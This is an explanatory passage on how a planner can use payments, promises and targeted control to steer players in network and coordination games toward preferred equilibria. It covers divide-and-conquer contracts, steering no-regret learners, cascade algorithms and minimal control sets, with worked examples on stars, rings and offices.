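Chen and colleagues also characterise the sets that cost nothing. A set that allows each player certain actions and rules out the rest is a promise-Nash equilibrium if, for every ruled-out action, the player has an allowed action that does at least as well whatever allowed actions the others choose. If each player has only one allowed action, this is an ordinary pure equilibrium.

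Their theorem states that a set has zero cost exactly when it is a promise-Nash equilibrium. The "only when" half holds if every allowed action has to remain undominated. If the planner only wants players to end up somewhere in the set, the set only has to contain a promise-Nash equilibrium. Suppose she wants the hub of the star to invest and does not mind what the leaves do. This set is not a promise-Nash equilibrium, because the hub would rather not invest when a leaf does. But the promises in the table still lead players, at no cost, to the hub-only equilibrium inside the set. Finding such a subset is hard, although checking one is easy when the payoffs are listed in full.

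### Payments for a player's own action

Many contracts pay people only for their own actions. On the star, a planner limited to such contracts could still move the players by paying the hub slightly more than 0.5 for investing. But she would owe the hub this payment for as long as the contract ran, even after the leaves had stopped investing and the hub no longer needed it.

In coordination games, the extra cost comes from players' doubts about what the others will do. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) analyses a planner who wants people or firms to join a project, such as shops opening in a new mall. Suppose there are two shops. Each can earn 10 elsewhere, but in the mall each earns 4 if the other opens there too and nothing if it doesn't. Assume a shop opens in the mall if it is indifferent.

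If the planner pays each shop 6, both opening is an equilibrium, since each then gets 10. This costs 12. But both staying away is also an equilibrium, because a shop that opens alone gets only 6. To rule this out, the planner can pay the first shop 10, so that it opens whatever the second does. The second shop then knows the first will open, so it needs only 6. Making opening the only equilibrium therefore costs 16, which is 4 more.

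This is a divide-and-conquer scheme. The planner ranks the players and pays each one just enough that she would join even if everyone ranked below her stayed out, provided everyone ranked above her joins. If the outside option is worth *r* to each player, the first player gets *r*, and each later player gets *r* minus the benefit she receives when those ranked above her join. Joining is then a dominant action for the first player, for the second given that the first joins, and so on down the list.

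Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what a planner loses when she cannot coordinate players on her preferred equilibrium. According to the summary of Segal's result in Chan (2025), *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, when players' actions are complements, any scheme that makes the target the unique equilibrium must lead players there step by step.

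The two shops are identical, but one receives 10 and the other 6. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter found the same pattern in teams whose members' efforts raise the chance that a project succeeds: the cheapest scheme may have to give different rewards to identical people who all do the same thing. Every member needs a different reward if and only if there are increasing returns to scale.

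This unequal treatment depends on players knowing about one another's offers. In Halac (2020), a planner tells each team member only her own bonus and the probabilities of different rankings. Each bonus makes working worthwhile if higher-ranked members work. When members are identical, the cheapest such scheme gives everyone the same bonus.

Privacy can also prevent divide-and-conquer offers. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that such offers cannot occur in equilibrium if offers are private and players have passive beliefs. A player with passive beliefs who gets an unexpected offer does not change her mind about what others have been offered.

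### Who should get the most

When players differ, the ranking affects the cost. For each pair, the planner saves the benefit that the lower-ranked player gets from the higher-ranked one, so she would like the player who benefits more to rank lower. Suppose the first shop gains 6 from the second, and the second gains 2 from the first. Ranking the second shop higher costs 14, with 10 paid to the second shop and 4 to the first, while the opposite order would cost 18.

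Bernstein and Winter treat these comparisons as a tournament, in which player *i* beats player *j* if *j* gains more from *i* than *i* gains from *j*. If the results contain no cycles, the ranking follows directly and the total cost for *n* players is

*nr* − ½(*K*agg + *K*asym),

where *K*agg is the sum of all the benefits that players bring one another, and *K*asym is the sum over all pairs of the difference between the two players' benefits. In the example with unequal shops, this is 20 − ½(8 + 4) = 14. If *i* beats *j*, *j* beats *k* and *k* beats *i*, any ranking must go against at least one result. The planner then picks the ranking that makes these reversals cost as little as possible in total.

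If the planner could rely on players to choose the equilibrium she prefers, she would pay only *nr* − *K*agg. Making it the unique equilibrium costs ½(*K*agg − *K*asym) more. The extra is half the total benefits when every pair is symmetric, and zero when only one player in each pair benefits.

The player who brings the most total benefit to others need not come first. In one of Bernstein and Winter's examples, four players each have an outside option worth 20, and the cheapest payments are 20, 17, 14 and 10. The player who gets 20 brings less total benefit to the others than the player who gets 17. The order depends on how each player compares with each other player.

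Even when one player has many more links than the others, that player's rank may not affect the total payment. Suppose that a hub and five leaves are deciding whether to join a platform, that each link is worth 1 to each of its two players if both join, and that everyone's outside option is worth 6. If the hub ranks first, the planner pays the hub 6 and each leaf 5, for a total of 31. If the hub ranks last, she pays each leaf 6 and the hub 1, which is also 31. The totals match because each link reduces her payments by 1, whichever of its two players ranks first.

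Chan proves a general version of this for a broad class of network games. The best ranking orders players from lowest to highest by how much each values the benefits of her links, divided by how much her own actions matter to her neighbours. The shape of the network doesn't affect the ranking, because a well-connected player both brings benefits to many neighbours and receives benefits from them, and the two effects cancel out. Her payment can still depend on her position in the network, as the hub's does here.

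Chan also shows that such a scheme is optimal even if the planner expects players to settle on the equilibrium with the highest potential, and under any more pessimistic expectation. The theorem covers some games with substitutes as well as complements, but not the best-shot game on the star, because its payoffs do not meet Chan's definition of a weighted potential game. In a weighted potential game, a player's gain from switching is always a fixed multiple of the change in potential.

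The planner could avoid the extra cost of divide-and-conquer if she could make payments depend on what others do. With the two identical shops, she could promise each 6 if the other opens and 10 if the other does not. Opening would then be the unique equilibrium, and she would pay 12 instead of 16. This is a *k*-implementation. The price formula also gives 12, because without payments each shop would gain 6 by leaving the mall.

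Real contracts often do not work this way. Bernstein and Winter note that there is no evidence of such conditions in data that Gould and colleagues collected on more than 2,500 shops in 35 large American malls. They suggest that conditional contracts may be too complex, especially when shops join at different times and stay for years. The same data fit the idea that shops should get better terms if they attract customers for others. Large "anchor" stores occupied over 58% of the space on average but paid only 10% of the rent.

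### Players who learn over many rounds

In the models so far, players either avoid dominated actions or switch to best responses. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) ask what a planner can do when she knows only that players learn reasonably well over *T* rounds. They measure learning by regret. A player's regret after the last round is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned if played in every round, against what the others actually did, minus the total the player received. Both totals include the planner's payments.

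A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round falls towards zero as *T* grows. Standard learning algorithms achieve this, with total regret growing roughly as √*T*. No-regret learning alone does not get players out of a bad equilibrium. If the leaves of the star invest in every round and the center never does, nobody has any regret, because no player could have done better with a different fixed action.

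Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game and every length of time. They use a two-player coordination game in which the players favour an equilibrium that the planner does not want. After an initial period, the players leave that equilibrium only in rounds when her payments stop it from being one, and in those rounds they choose actions that collect more than ½ from her. With a budget of *B*, she can make this happen fewer than 2*B* times. In all later rounds the players are back in the unwanted equilibrium, and their regret is low enough for them to count as no-regret learners.

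Under best-response dynamics, a temporary payment can still move the star permanently, as shown earlier, because nobody gains by leaving the new equilibrium. The planner needs a growing budget here because she assumes only that players are no-regret learners, who could all return to the old equilibrium together without building up much regret.

But the total can grow slowly enough that the average payment per round approaches zero. Suppose all payoffs before payments lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the planner pays every player who takes their target action a small bonus α, plus 1 if at least one other player has departed from the target.

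The extra 1 offsets anything a player could gain by deviating when others don't play their target actions. When the others all do, she gains nothing by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium. Her target action is therefore always better than any alternative by at least α.

This makes it possible to work out how long steering takes, leaving aside constants that depend on the game:

1. Each round in which a player departs from her target action adds at least α to her regret.
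2. Total regret is about √*T*, so she departs in at most about √*T*/α rounds. This is a share *T*^(−1/2)/α of all rounds.
3. The average payment to a player is about α, plus the share of rounds in which someone else departs, so it is at most about α + *T*^(−1/2)/α.

A larger bonus α brings players to the target sooner but costs more once they are there. Setting α to about *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, balances the two effects. The average payment and the distance from the target then both fall as *T*^(−1/4), so reducing them by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Total spending still grows, roughly as *T*^(3/4).

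The planner can do better on the star, because each player there strictly prefers her target action when the others play theirs. If the planner raises the conditional promises in the table from 0.5 to 0.6, the target action is always better by at least 0.1, and no bonus is needed at the target. Players then deviate from the target in at most a constant times √*T* rounds, and the planner pays only in those rounds. The average payment and the distance from the target both fall as *T*^(−1/2).

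Steering becomes harder in games with several stages if the planner sees only the path of play, the moves that players actually make. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game. The *T*^(−1/4) rate would still hold if she could also see what each player would have done in situations that did not arise.

In their example, each of *n* players chooses between cooperating and playing safe without knowing which of two situations she is in. In the first, she chooses alone and gets ½ for playing safe and nothing for cooperating. In the second, the players choose in turn, and each gets 1 if they all cooperate, but everyone gets nothing as soon as one plays safe. Everyone cooperating is the best equilibrium, but everyone playing safe is also an equilibrium.

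The planner could move players out of the safe equilibrium by rewarding a player for cooperating when she is alone. But the planner would have to keep paying this reward after everyone had started to cooperate, so the average payment would not fall to zero. The only other useful time to pay a player is when she chooses first in the group and cooperates, and the next player plays safe. A player who switches to cooperating from the safe equilibrium reaches this point only 1/*n* as often as she finds herself alone, so the reward would have to be at least about *n*/2, which exceeds any fixed limit if there are enough players.

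Steering is possible again if the largest payment can grow with the number of rounds, *T*, as *T*^(1/8). The average payment then falls as *T*^(−1/8). Over 100 million rounds, it shrinks by a factor of 10, compared with 100 at the *T*^(−1/4) rate. The difficulty does not arise in the best-shot game when everyone chooses at the same time, because the path of play is then just the list of everyone's actions.

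Zhang and colleagues also consider planners without a fixed pure target. If the best equilibrium requires players to randomise, payments that average to zero may not be enough, and the planner may also have to recommend actions. If she does so and sees players' full plans, she can work out the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at a rate of *T*^(−1/6). She still needs to know the game, and learning players' payoffs while steering is a separate problem.

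## Starting a cascade in coordination games

A planner who can pay players only for their own actions has an easier task in a coordination game than in a best-shot game, because each player who switches makes that player's neighbours easier to persuade. Suppose the players on the earlier star, with one hub and five leaves, choose between the old and new programs from the office example. Sharing the new program with a neighbour is worth 2, and sharing the old one is worth 1. Everyone starts on the old program. Switching alone would reduce a leaf's payoff by 1 and the hub's by 5.

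Suppose the planner pays two leaves slightly more than 1 each to switch. The hub would now get 4 from the new program and 3 from the old, so she switches without payment, and the other three leaves follow her. This chain of switches is a cascade. The planner spends about 2 in each round it pays the leaves, and welfare rises from 10 to 20 a round. Below, A is the action the planner wants and B is the alternative.

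### Why the planner can predict the result

In the best-shot game, the activation order can decide which equilibrium the players reach. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, proved that when a planner rewards A in a two-action coordination game already at an equilibrium, the order does not affect which equilibrium the players reach next. Nobody leaves A after the planner offers the rewards.

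The first claim holds because the first player to leave A would have no reason to do so. A was a best response for her earlier, either at the initial equilibrium or when she switched to A. No neighbour has left A since then, and some may have joined, so A is at least as attractive to her as before.

For the second claim, suppose that some players switch to A under one activation order but never under another. Take the earliest of them to switch. Everyone who switched before her also switches eventually under the other order. At her next turn after that, she has at least as many neighbours on A as when she switched under the first order, so she switches too, which contradicts the assumption.

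Both arguments assume that every player keeps getting turns and breaks ties consistently. Beyond that, they use only the fact that additional A-players never make anyone less inclined to play A. The theorem therefore also covers players who copy their highest-earning neighbour, as long as every player earns more from a neighbour who matches her than from one who does not. When actions are substitutes, rewarding one player can make her neighbours switch away from A, and the first claim fails.

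The outcome also depends on the players' starting actions. If two linked players want to match but start on different actions, whoever moves first adopts the other's action, so the order of moves decides the outcome. Sakhaei and colleagues describe three players on a ring, each of whom copies the next. If they start on A, B and A and always move in the same order around the ring, they never settle, but if the order is random, they settle with probability one.

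The guarantee can also fail when players have three or more actions. Suppose a player wants to match as many of her seven neighbours as possible. Four of them use program B and three use program C, so she uses B. If the planner pays two of the B-users to switch to A, C becomes the most common program among her neighbours and she switches to C. The reward for A has then caused a switch from B to C, and what happens next may depend on the order in which players move.

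### The smallest uniform reward

The simplest policy is to offer everyone the same reward for choosing A. The planner can find the smallest reward that works by binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle value of a sorted list and discards half the list. Binary search works here because a larger reward never wins over fewer players. Raising the reward after the players have settled is the same as offering a new reward at an equilibrium, which never moves anyone away from A.

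She first needs a list of candidates. With the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* defined earlier, a best-responding player with *k* neighbours, *m* of them on A, switches for any payment above

*k*(*d* − *b*) − *m*(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

On the star, this is 1 for a leaf while the hub uses the old program. For the hub, it is 5 when no leaf has switched, 2 when one has, and negative once two have. The candidates are therefore 0, 1, 2 and 5. A reward just above 0 persuades nobody to switch. A reward just above 1 works because all the leaves accept it and the hub then switches too, so the answer is 1.

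A player with *k* neighbours has at most *k* + 1 critical values, one for each possible number of neighbours on A, so a network of 100 players and 200 links has at most 500. Binary search needs about nine tests to find the right one. Each test is a simulation with at most 100 switches, since nobody switches back, and the planner can process the switches in any order.

On the star, though, the uniform policy costs 6 a round once everyone has switched, three times as much as paying only two leaves. The uniform policy also pays the hub and the other three leaves, who would have switched without payment.

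### Choosing whom to reward

Riehl and colleagues therefore also designed an algorithm that offers different rewards to different players. For players who best respond, it works as follows:

1. For each player still on B, calculate the smallest reward that would make her switch now.
2. Simulate the cascade that would follow if she did.
3. Score her by dividing the progress made in that cascade by the reward, or by a power β of the reward.
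4. Give the player with the highest score slightly more than her smallest reward, and let the network settle.
5. Repeat from the new equilibrium until everyone is on A. If the planner has a fixed budget, stop when she can't afford another player.

Players who come later can need less inducement, as in divide-and-conquer payments. Here each player responds only to what her neighbours are doing now, so the planner does not have to account for what players expect of one another.

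Riehl and colleagues measure progress by the rise in a potential function and call their method iterative potential-to-reward optimisation (IPRO). In the version for best-responding players that Sakhaei and colleagues give, each new A-player raises the potential by her number of links minus one, so well-connected players add the most and a player with only one link adds nothing. Sakhaei and colleagues' own method, iterative number-to-reward optimisation (INRO), counts the players won over instead. It needs no potential function, so a planner can use it on networks that mix best-responders with imitators, for which nobody had found a potential. The running time of either method grows at most with the cube of the number of players.

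The power β affects how much the algorithm spends. Suppose β = 1 and progress is the number of players won. On the star, paying the hub 5 wins all six players, for a score of 6/5, while paying a leaf 1 wins only that leaf, for a score of 1. The algorithm therefore picks the hub and spends 5, when 2 would have been enough. With β = 4, the value that Sakhaei and colleagues used for IPRO in their simulations, the hub's score falls to about 0.01 and the leaf's stays at 1, so the algorithm picks a leaf. Paying a second leaf then sets off the cascade, for a total of 2.

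A high β can also make the algorithm choose badly. A player who costs 2 and brings in ten others scores 11/16, less than a player who costs 1 and brings in nobody. The algorithm would pay the cheaper player first, even if she would have followed the other player for free.

Both papers define a reward as a rate added to a player's payoff from each of her links, and their algorithms are designed to minimise the sum of these rates. On the star, the hub needs a rate of 1, the same as a leaf, so paying the hub alone is the best policy by this measure. But the hub has five links and receives 5 in total, while two leaves together receive 2. A planner who cares about total spending should multiply each player's rate by her number of links before comparing players.

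### How close the algorithms come to the cheapest rewards

Riehl and colleagues tested IPRO on players who imitate their highest-earning neighbour. The planner rewards a player who already uses A, so that her neighbours see her doing well and copy her. If nobody uses A at the start, no reward can work. They used random geometric networks, which scatter players over a square and link every pair within a certain distance. The table gives the average reward that each rule needed to move everyone to A.

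| Rule for choosing the next player | Networks of various sizes | 20 players, sparse to dense networks | 20 players, payoffs more or less varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Largest rise in potential | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.131 |
| Highest earner | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.121 |
| Smallest reward | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| Most links | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| IPRO | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
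| Optimum | – | 0.063 | 0.116 |

IPRO came within 2% of the optimum on the 20-player networks. Choosing the player with the most links came within 5% and tied with IPRO on the networks of various sizes, and it doesn't require simulating cascades. Choosing by the rise in potential alone, ignoring cost, did worse than every other rule except random choice.

In *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks*, the same three researchers reported near-optimal targeted rewards across a wide range of networks of players who best respond. The saving from targeting grew with network size for these players but shrank with it for imitators.

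Sakhaei and colleagues compared INRO with IPRO on best-responders, imitators and mixtures of the two. The best-responders all started on B, with thresholds drawn evenly between 0 and 2/3. Each test used 100 random networks. INRO did about as well as IPRO, and came close to the optimum on networks of 5 to 15 players, the only sizes for which the researchers calculated the optimum. On larger networks, of up to 140 players, they could compare the algorithms only with one another. Finding the optimum requires searching through every order in which the planner could pay players, and Cao (2023) writes in *Control of networked coordination games* that researchers conjecture the exact problem to be computationally hard.

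Thresholds near zero also make cascades easy to start. A player with a threshold of 0.05 and ten neighbours switches as soon as one neighbour does. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence about populations in which everyone is reluctant to switch.

### Controlling players instead of pricing them

Some planners care more about how many players they must approach than about what each one costs. A company might give its product to a few people and hope the rest will buy it. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2022), in *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*, look for the smallest control set, which is a group of players who, if made to take A, bring all the others to A through best responses. In their definition, an indifferent player can switch to A.

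A proposed control set is easy to check. We start with its members on A and everyone else on B, then switch players from B to A one at a time, whenever A is a best response, until no such player remains on B. The group is a control set if and only if everyone ends up on A. With *n* players and *s* of them in the group, this takes at most (*n* − *s*)(*n* − *s* + 1)/2 best-response calculations, or 4,095 for a group of 10 among 100 players. The order of the switches doesn't matter, for the reason given above. Adding members to a control set always produces another control set.

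When every player has a link to every other, there is a formula for the smallest size. Let *F*(*z*) be the share of players whose threshold is at most *z*. Como and colleagues give the size as

*M* = ⌈*n* · sup(*z* − *F*(*z*))⌉,

where sup is the least upper bound over all *z* from 0 to 1, and the brackets mean rounding up. When a share *z* of the players are on A, only players with thresholds up to *z* are willing to join them. If *F*(*z*) is smaller than *z*, the cascade runs out of willing players, and the planner has to make up the largest such shortfall.

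Suppose ten fully connected players each have a threshold of one half. *F*(*z*) is 0 for *z* below one half and 1 from there on, so the largest shortfall is 0.5 and *M* is 5. Counting directly gives the same answer. With five players under control, each of the others sees five of her nine neighbours on A, which is more than half, but with four under control she sees only four of nine, which is below her threshold.

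The formula can give one player too many. For nine players it gives ⌈4.5⌉ = 5, but four are enough if indifferent players switch, because each of the other five then has exactly four of her eight neighbours on A. A caption in the same paper gives the correct number, *n*/2 rounded down. For a common threshold θ, counting neighbours directly gives ⌈(*n* − 1)θ⌉, which at θ = 1/2 is 5 for ten players and 4 for nine.

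When thresholds differ, the planner should control the most reluctant players. Suppose five of the ten players have a threshold of 0.3 and five have a threshold of 0.9. The shortfall is largest just below 0.9, at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so she must control four players. If she controls four reluctant players, the five willing ones see four of nine neighbours on A and join. The last reluctant player then sees all nine on A and joins too. If she controls four willing players instead, the fifth joins them, but the reluctant players see only five of nine neighbours on A and stay on B. This advice assumes everyone is equally hard to control. A planner who has to compensate players for switching may find the reluctant ones too expensive.

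On a ring, each player has two neighbours. If thresholds are one half and indifferent players switch to A, controlling one player is enough for a ring of any size. Each of her neighbours then has one of two neighbours on A and switches, then the next players do, and so on round the ring. If indifferent players stay put, a player switches only when both neighbours are on A. Two adjacent uncontrolled players would each wait for the other forever, so the planner has to control at least every second player. In a ring of ten, this change in the tie rule raises the number of controlled players needed from one to five.

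### Groups that keep a cascade out

A cascade stops when it meets a group whose members link mostly to one another. Como and colleagues describe such groups using a measure they credit to Morris's 2000 work on contagion. A group is α-cohesive if every member has at least a share α of her neighbours inside it. If all players have threshold θ, a group playing B stays on B whatever players outside it do, provided each member has more than a share 1 − θ of her neighbours inside, because the share outside is then below her threshold.

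In a network of two offices with five people each, everyone is linked to all the colleagues in her own office, and a single link joins one person in each office. Everyone's threshold is one half. Even if the whole first office is on A, the linked person in the second office sees only one of her five neighbours on A, and her colleagues see none, so A cannot spread from the first office to the second. To move everyone to A, the planner has to control two people in each office, four in all.

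A set of players is a control set if and only if the players outside it contain no group in which every member has more than a fraction 1 − θ of her neighbours inside the group. Checking every possible group is impractical because the number of groups doubles with each extra player, but the condition explains why the size of the smallest control set varies so much between networks.

In a fully connected network with thresholds of one half, the planner must control about half the players, however large the network is. On a square grid, a diagonal line of players is enough, because each player beside the line has two neighbours on it. The diagonal contains 10 players out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. On a tree, a network with no loops, controlling every player next to a leaf is enough, though a smaller set may exist. On the star, the hub is the only such player.

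### Finding the smallest control set

Como and colleagues prove that, for general networks, deciding whether a control set of a given size exists is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is easy to check. This holds even in the majority game, where every player has a threshold of one half.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a set of clauses, each with three conditions such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false". To solve it, each variable must be set to true or false so that at least one condition in every clause holds. The network has a pair of players for each variable, one for true and one for false. The planner can control one more player than there are variables. The network is built so that the planner can do no better than to control one player from each pair, plus a helper linked to every clause. Each clause is also a player,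 whose four neighbours are the helper and the players for its three conditions. She switches to A when two of these neighbours are on A. Since the helper is always on A, she needs only one of her conditions to hold. The planner can therefore start a full cascade only if the puzzle has a solution.

A natural shortcut is to add the most useful player at each step. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) proved a guarantee for this greedy method when the planner has a fixed number of players to choose and thresholds are random. Their guarantee depends on diminishing returns, where each extra player adds less to the expected spread than she would have added earlier. When thresholds are known and fixed, returns can increase instead. Among the ten fully connected players, controlling the first four wins over nobody else, but adding a fifth wins over the remaining five. Looking only one step ahead therefore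 does not show whether the early choices are building towards a cascade.

Como and colleagues instead start with a control set that certainly works, the set of all players, and try to shrink it at random:

1. Pick a player at random and check whether A would be a best response for her if all the other members of the set were on A and everyone else was on B.
2. If it would not, change nothing.
3. If it would and she is in the set, remove her.
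4. If it would and she is outside the set, add her with a small probability ε.

A player removed in step 3 would switch to A on her own, so every set the search visits is a control set. After a long run, the probability that the search is at a particular set of size *s* is proportional to ε^*s*, so for small ε it spends nearly all its time at the smallest sets.

The additions in step 4 keep the search from getting stuck. On a ring of four players with thresholds of one half, the search may reach a set of two players opposite each other. It can remove neither, because both neighbours of each are outside the set, yet either one alone would be enough to start the cascade. If the search adds a third player, it can then remove the first two one at a time, leaving only the third.

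On this ring, every non-empty group is a control set, so the long-run probabilities are easy to calculate. With ε = 0.3, the search is at a single-player set about 65% of the time, and with ε = 0.01 about 98.5%, but with the smaller value it takes much longer to leave the set of two opposite players. Como and colleagues used ε = 0.3, skipped the steps in which nothing changes, and kept the smallest set found.

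Their simulations used the majority game on Erdős–Rényi networks of up to 70 players, with 100*n*² steps per run. The networks had either 40% of all possible links or a share of 4 log(*n*)/*n*, about 24% for 70 players. On networks small enough to check every group, the search found the true minimum. On one network of 100 players, 100 runs ended with sets of nearly the same size.

They then tried the same number of players, choosing those with the most links. On the larger networks, this brought only about 30% of the players to A. Well-connected players may share many neighbours and leave other parts of the network untouched. In the two offices, the two best-connected people win over nobody.

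In another comparison, each simple rule added players until it had a control set. Choosing the best-connected players produced sets about as large as those from a greedy rule, which picked the best-connected player still on B and let the cascade run before picking the next. The random search matched the greedy rule's set sizes given similar computing time, and found smaller sets when it ran for longer. The greedy rule ranked players by their links rather than by how many others they would cause to switch, so the experiment did not test anything like INRO. The networks were also denser than most social networks, where cohesive groups are likely to matter more.

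### Levels of effort and changing targets

Many decisions are about how much to do, such as how many hours to study with friends. *Optimal Intervention in Non-Binary Super-Modular Games* (Messina, Como and colleagues, 2023) extends the random search to such games. The planner sets a minimum level for each player, and higher minimums cost more. The search looks for the cheapest set of minimums from which best responses lead everyone to the highest level. Because the levels are ordered, the difficulty with programs A, B and C does not arise.

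Players can be rewarded for meeting the minimum instead of being ordered to meet it. In one example, a player who would choose effort *a* if she had no neighbours gets a reward whenever her effort is at least *h*. The smallest reward that makes *h* worthwhile whatever the others do is ½(*h* − *a*)² if *h* is above *a*, and zero otherwise. Raising a player's effort from 1 to 3 costs 2, and raising it from 1 to 5 costs 8, so raising many players' efforts a little can cost less than raising one player's effort a lot.

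The extension requires each player's payoff to increase with effort up to some level and decrease beyond it. Otherwise a player may gain from raising effort slightly but gain even more from dropping to the lowest level. Because the search moves one level at a time, it would assume the player steps up, when a best-responding player would drop.

Cao considers a planner who can control only certain players but can change their actions over time to raise the sum of payoffs. Cao proposes Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation from repeated trials. Q-learning converges only if every combination of situation and action keeps recurring, but 20 players with two actions each can be in more than a million situations.

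### When the planner can stop paying

Withdrawing a reward for A has the same effect on a player's choice as offering a reward for B. In a two-action coordination game, the theorem about rewards therefore also applies to withdrawing them, with A and B swapped. If the planner withdraws a reward for A at an equilibrium, players can only move from A to B, and the order in which they move does not affect the final result. She can therefore predict that result by simulating their moves once, in any order, before she withdraws the reward.

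If everyone uses A and each player strictly prefers A when all her neighbours use it, the planner can withdraw all the rewards at once and nobody will switch to B. A player who prefers B even when all her neighbours use A needs a permanent reward, unless the others would stay on A without her.

If the planner has moved only part of the network to A, the players there will stay without rewards as long as each has more than her threshold share of neighbours on A. Cohesion can therefore keep a group on A, just as it can keep a cascade out of a group on B. In the two-office example, a planner who has moved only the first office to A can stop paying, because the linked person there still has four of her five neighbours on A and her colleagues have all of theirs.

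The planner can sometimes stop paying before the cascade finishes. On the star, she can stop as soon as two leaves and the hub have switched. The hub then has two of its five neighbours on the new program, which is more than its threshold of one third, and the two leaves match their only neighbour. Any other leaves that switch add to the hub's support. If she stops after the two leaves have switched but before the hub has, the leaves go back to the old program at their next turns.

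Ties make an early withdrawal riskier. Suppose ten players on a ring have thresholds of one half and choose at random when indifferent. While the planner holds one player on A, the group of A-players around that player grows and shrinks but cannot disappear, and it eventually fills the ring. If the planner releases the player when five in a row are on A, each change is equally likely to add or remove a member of the group, so the chance that all ten end up on A is one half. With eight in a row on A, the chance is 80%. Once all ten are on A, nobody is indifferent, so the planner can release the player safely.

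## Moving players when neighbours' efforts replace one's own

When actions are substitutes, rewarding one player for an action drives others away from it, which never happens in a two-action coordination game. If the planner pays a town to open a fire brigade, the next town closes its own, and a third town that relied on the second may then have to open one.

*Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) describes coordination games as supermodular, the formal term for having complements, and anti-coordination games, where players want to differ from their neighbours, as having a potential. A potential guarantees only that players who take turns will settle.

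In some games with substitutes, players may never settle. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) notes that an anti-coordination game may have no pure equilibrium, and that best responses can cycle even when there is one. The one-way ring of three players described earlier has no pure equilibrium. *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions* (2012) explains that neither problem arises when all neighbours play the same symmetric game with each other, because that game has a potential. The best-shot game with two-way links also has a potential, so the planner can count on players reaching an equilibrium and only has to influence which one.

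### Who takes over

Suppose A, B and C are all neighbours of one another, and only A invests. Investing costs A 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.9. The planner pays A slightly more than 0.5 to stop, since stopping would otherwise reduce A's payoff from 0.5 to 0. B and C then have no investing neighbour, so whichever revises first starts investing, and the other has no reason to invest. Welfare is 3 minus the investor's cost, so it rises from 2.5 to 2.8 if B revises first and falls to 2.1 if C does. Either outcome lasts after the planner stops paying, because A now has an investing neighbour.

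The planner can avoid this gamble by paying B to start instead of paying A to stop. If the payment is slightly above 0.2, B's best response is to invest. A then stops, and C never has a reason to start.

Paying someone to start investing can also have an uncertain result. Suppose a fourth player, D, has A as its only neighbour, and everyone's cost is 0.5. A alone invests, which serves all four. If the planner pays D to invest, A stops. B and C then have no investing neighbour, and whichever of them revises first starts investing. The network now has two investors, and welfare has fallen from 3.5 to 3.

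According to Dall'Asta and colleagues, a best-shot equilibrium adjusts randomly only when two linked players have both lost their only investing neighbour. They also prove that a payment changes behaviour only within two links of the player who receives it. When the planner pays a player to invest, her investing neighbours stop, and some of their neighbours may start. But a player starts only if none of her neighbours invests, so her decision gives nobody a reason to stop. In a coordination game, by contrast, controlling one player can convert a ring of any size.

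A planner who knows her target doesn't have to predict these reactions. She can get each target investor who is not yet investing to start by paying slightly more than that player's cost. Everyone outside the target set has a neighbour in it, so they all stop investing once the target investors have started. No two target investors are neighbours, so once the others have stopped, each target investor has no neighbour who invests and would keep investing without payment. If every player revises once per round, this takes at most two rounds, whatever order they revise in.

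The 20-player network has 128 equilibria, of which the worst has eight investors and the best has four. If investing costs 0.5, the planner can move players from the worst to the best by paying about 2 a round for at most two rounds. This raises welfare by 2 in every later round.

Fewer payments are sometimes enough. If the leaves of a star have such low costs that the planner wants them to replace the hub, she needs to pay only one leaf. The hub then stops exerting effort, and the other leaves start without payment.

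### How long to pay the hub

The usual problem on the star is the opposite one. Only the five leaves invest, investing costs each player 0.5 per round, and the planner pays the hub slightly more than that to take over. Once every leaf has stopped, the hub keeps investing without payment. If the payment ends sooner, she would rather rely on a leaf that still invests.

Suppose *m* leaves still invest when the planner withdraws, and every player is equally likely to revise next. The move succeeds only if all *m* leaves revise before the hub does, which has probability 1/(*m* + 1).

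| Leaves still investing | Social welfare at that point | Chance that the move survives if payment ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | 5.5 | 100% |

Total welfare is a poor guide to when to stop steering. When one leaf is still investing, most of the welfare gain has already occurred, but the move is as likely to fail as to last.

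When players revise in random order, it takes 13.7 turns on average for all five leaves to have had one. If six turns make a round, the planner pays the hub about 1.1 in total, and welfare is 2 higher in every later round. A planner who cannot see what the leaves are doing can keep paying for longer to be safer. After 30 turns, the chance that some leaf has not revised is only about 2%.

Players left to themselves often end up in equilibria like the one where only the leaves invest. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) reports simulations of the best-shot game on random networks of 10,000 players. Well-connected players tended not to invest, because a player stops as soon as any neighbour invests, and a player with many neighbours is more likely to have one who does. In the paper's approximation, the share of players who invest, ρ, solves ρ = e^(−*m*ρ), where *m* is the average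 number of links and the right-hand side is roughly the chance that none of a player's neighbours invests. The formula gives 30% for an average of four links and 17% for ten.

The temporary subsidy also relies on the hub being short-sighted. She ends up with 0.5 a round instead of the 1 she had before, and a hub who cared about the future would also want compensation for that lost income. If each round mattered to her 90% as much as the one before, the loss would be worth 5, about ten times the payment for a single round. She could also accept the payment and later stop investing. She would then get 0 instead of 0.5 until a leaf invested, and 1 a round after that.

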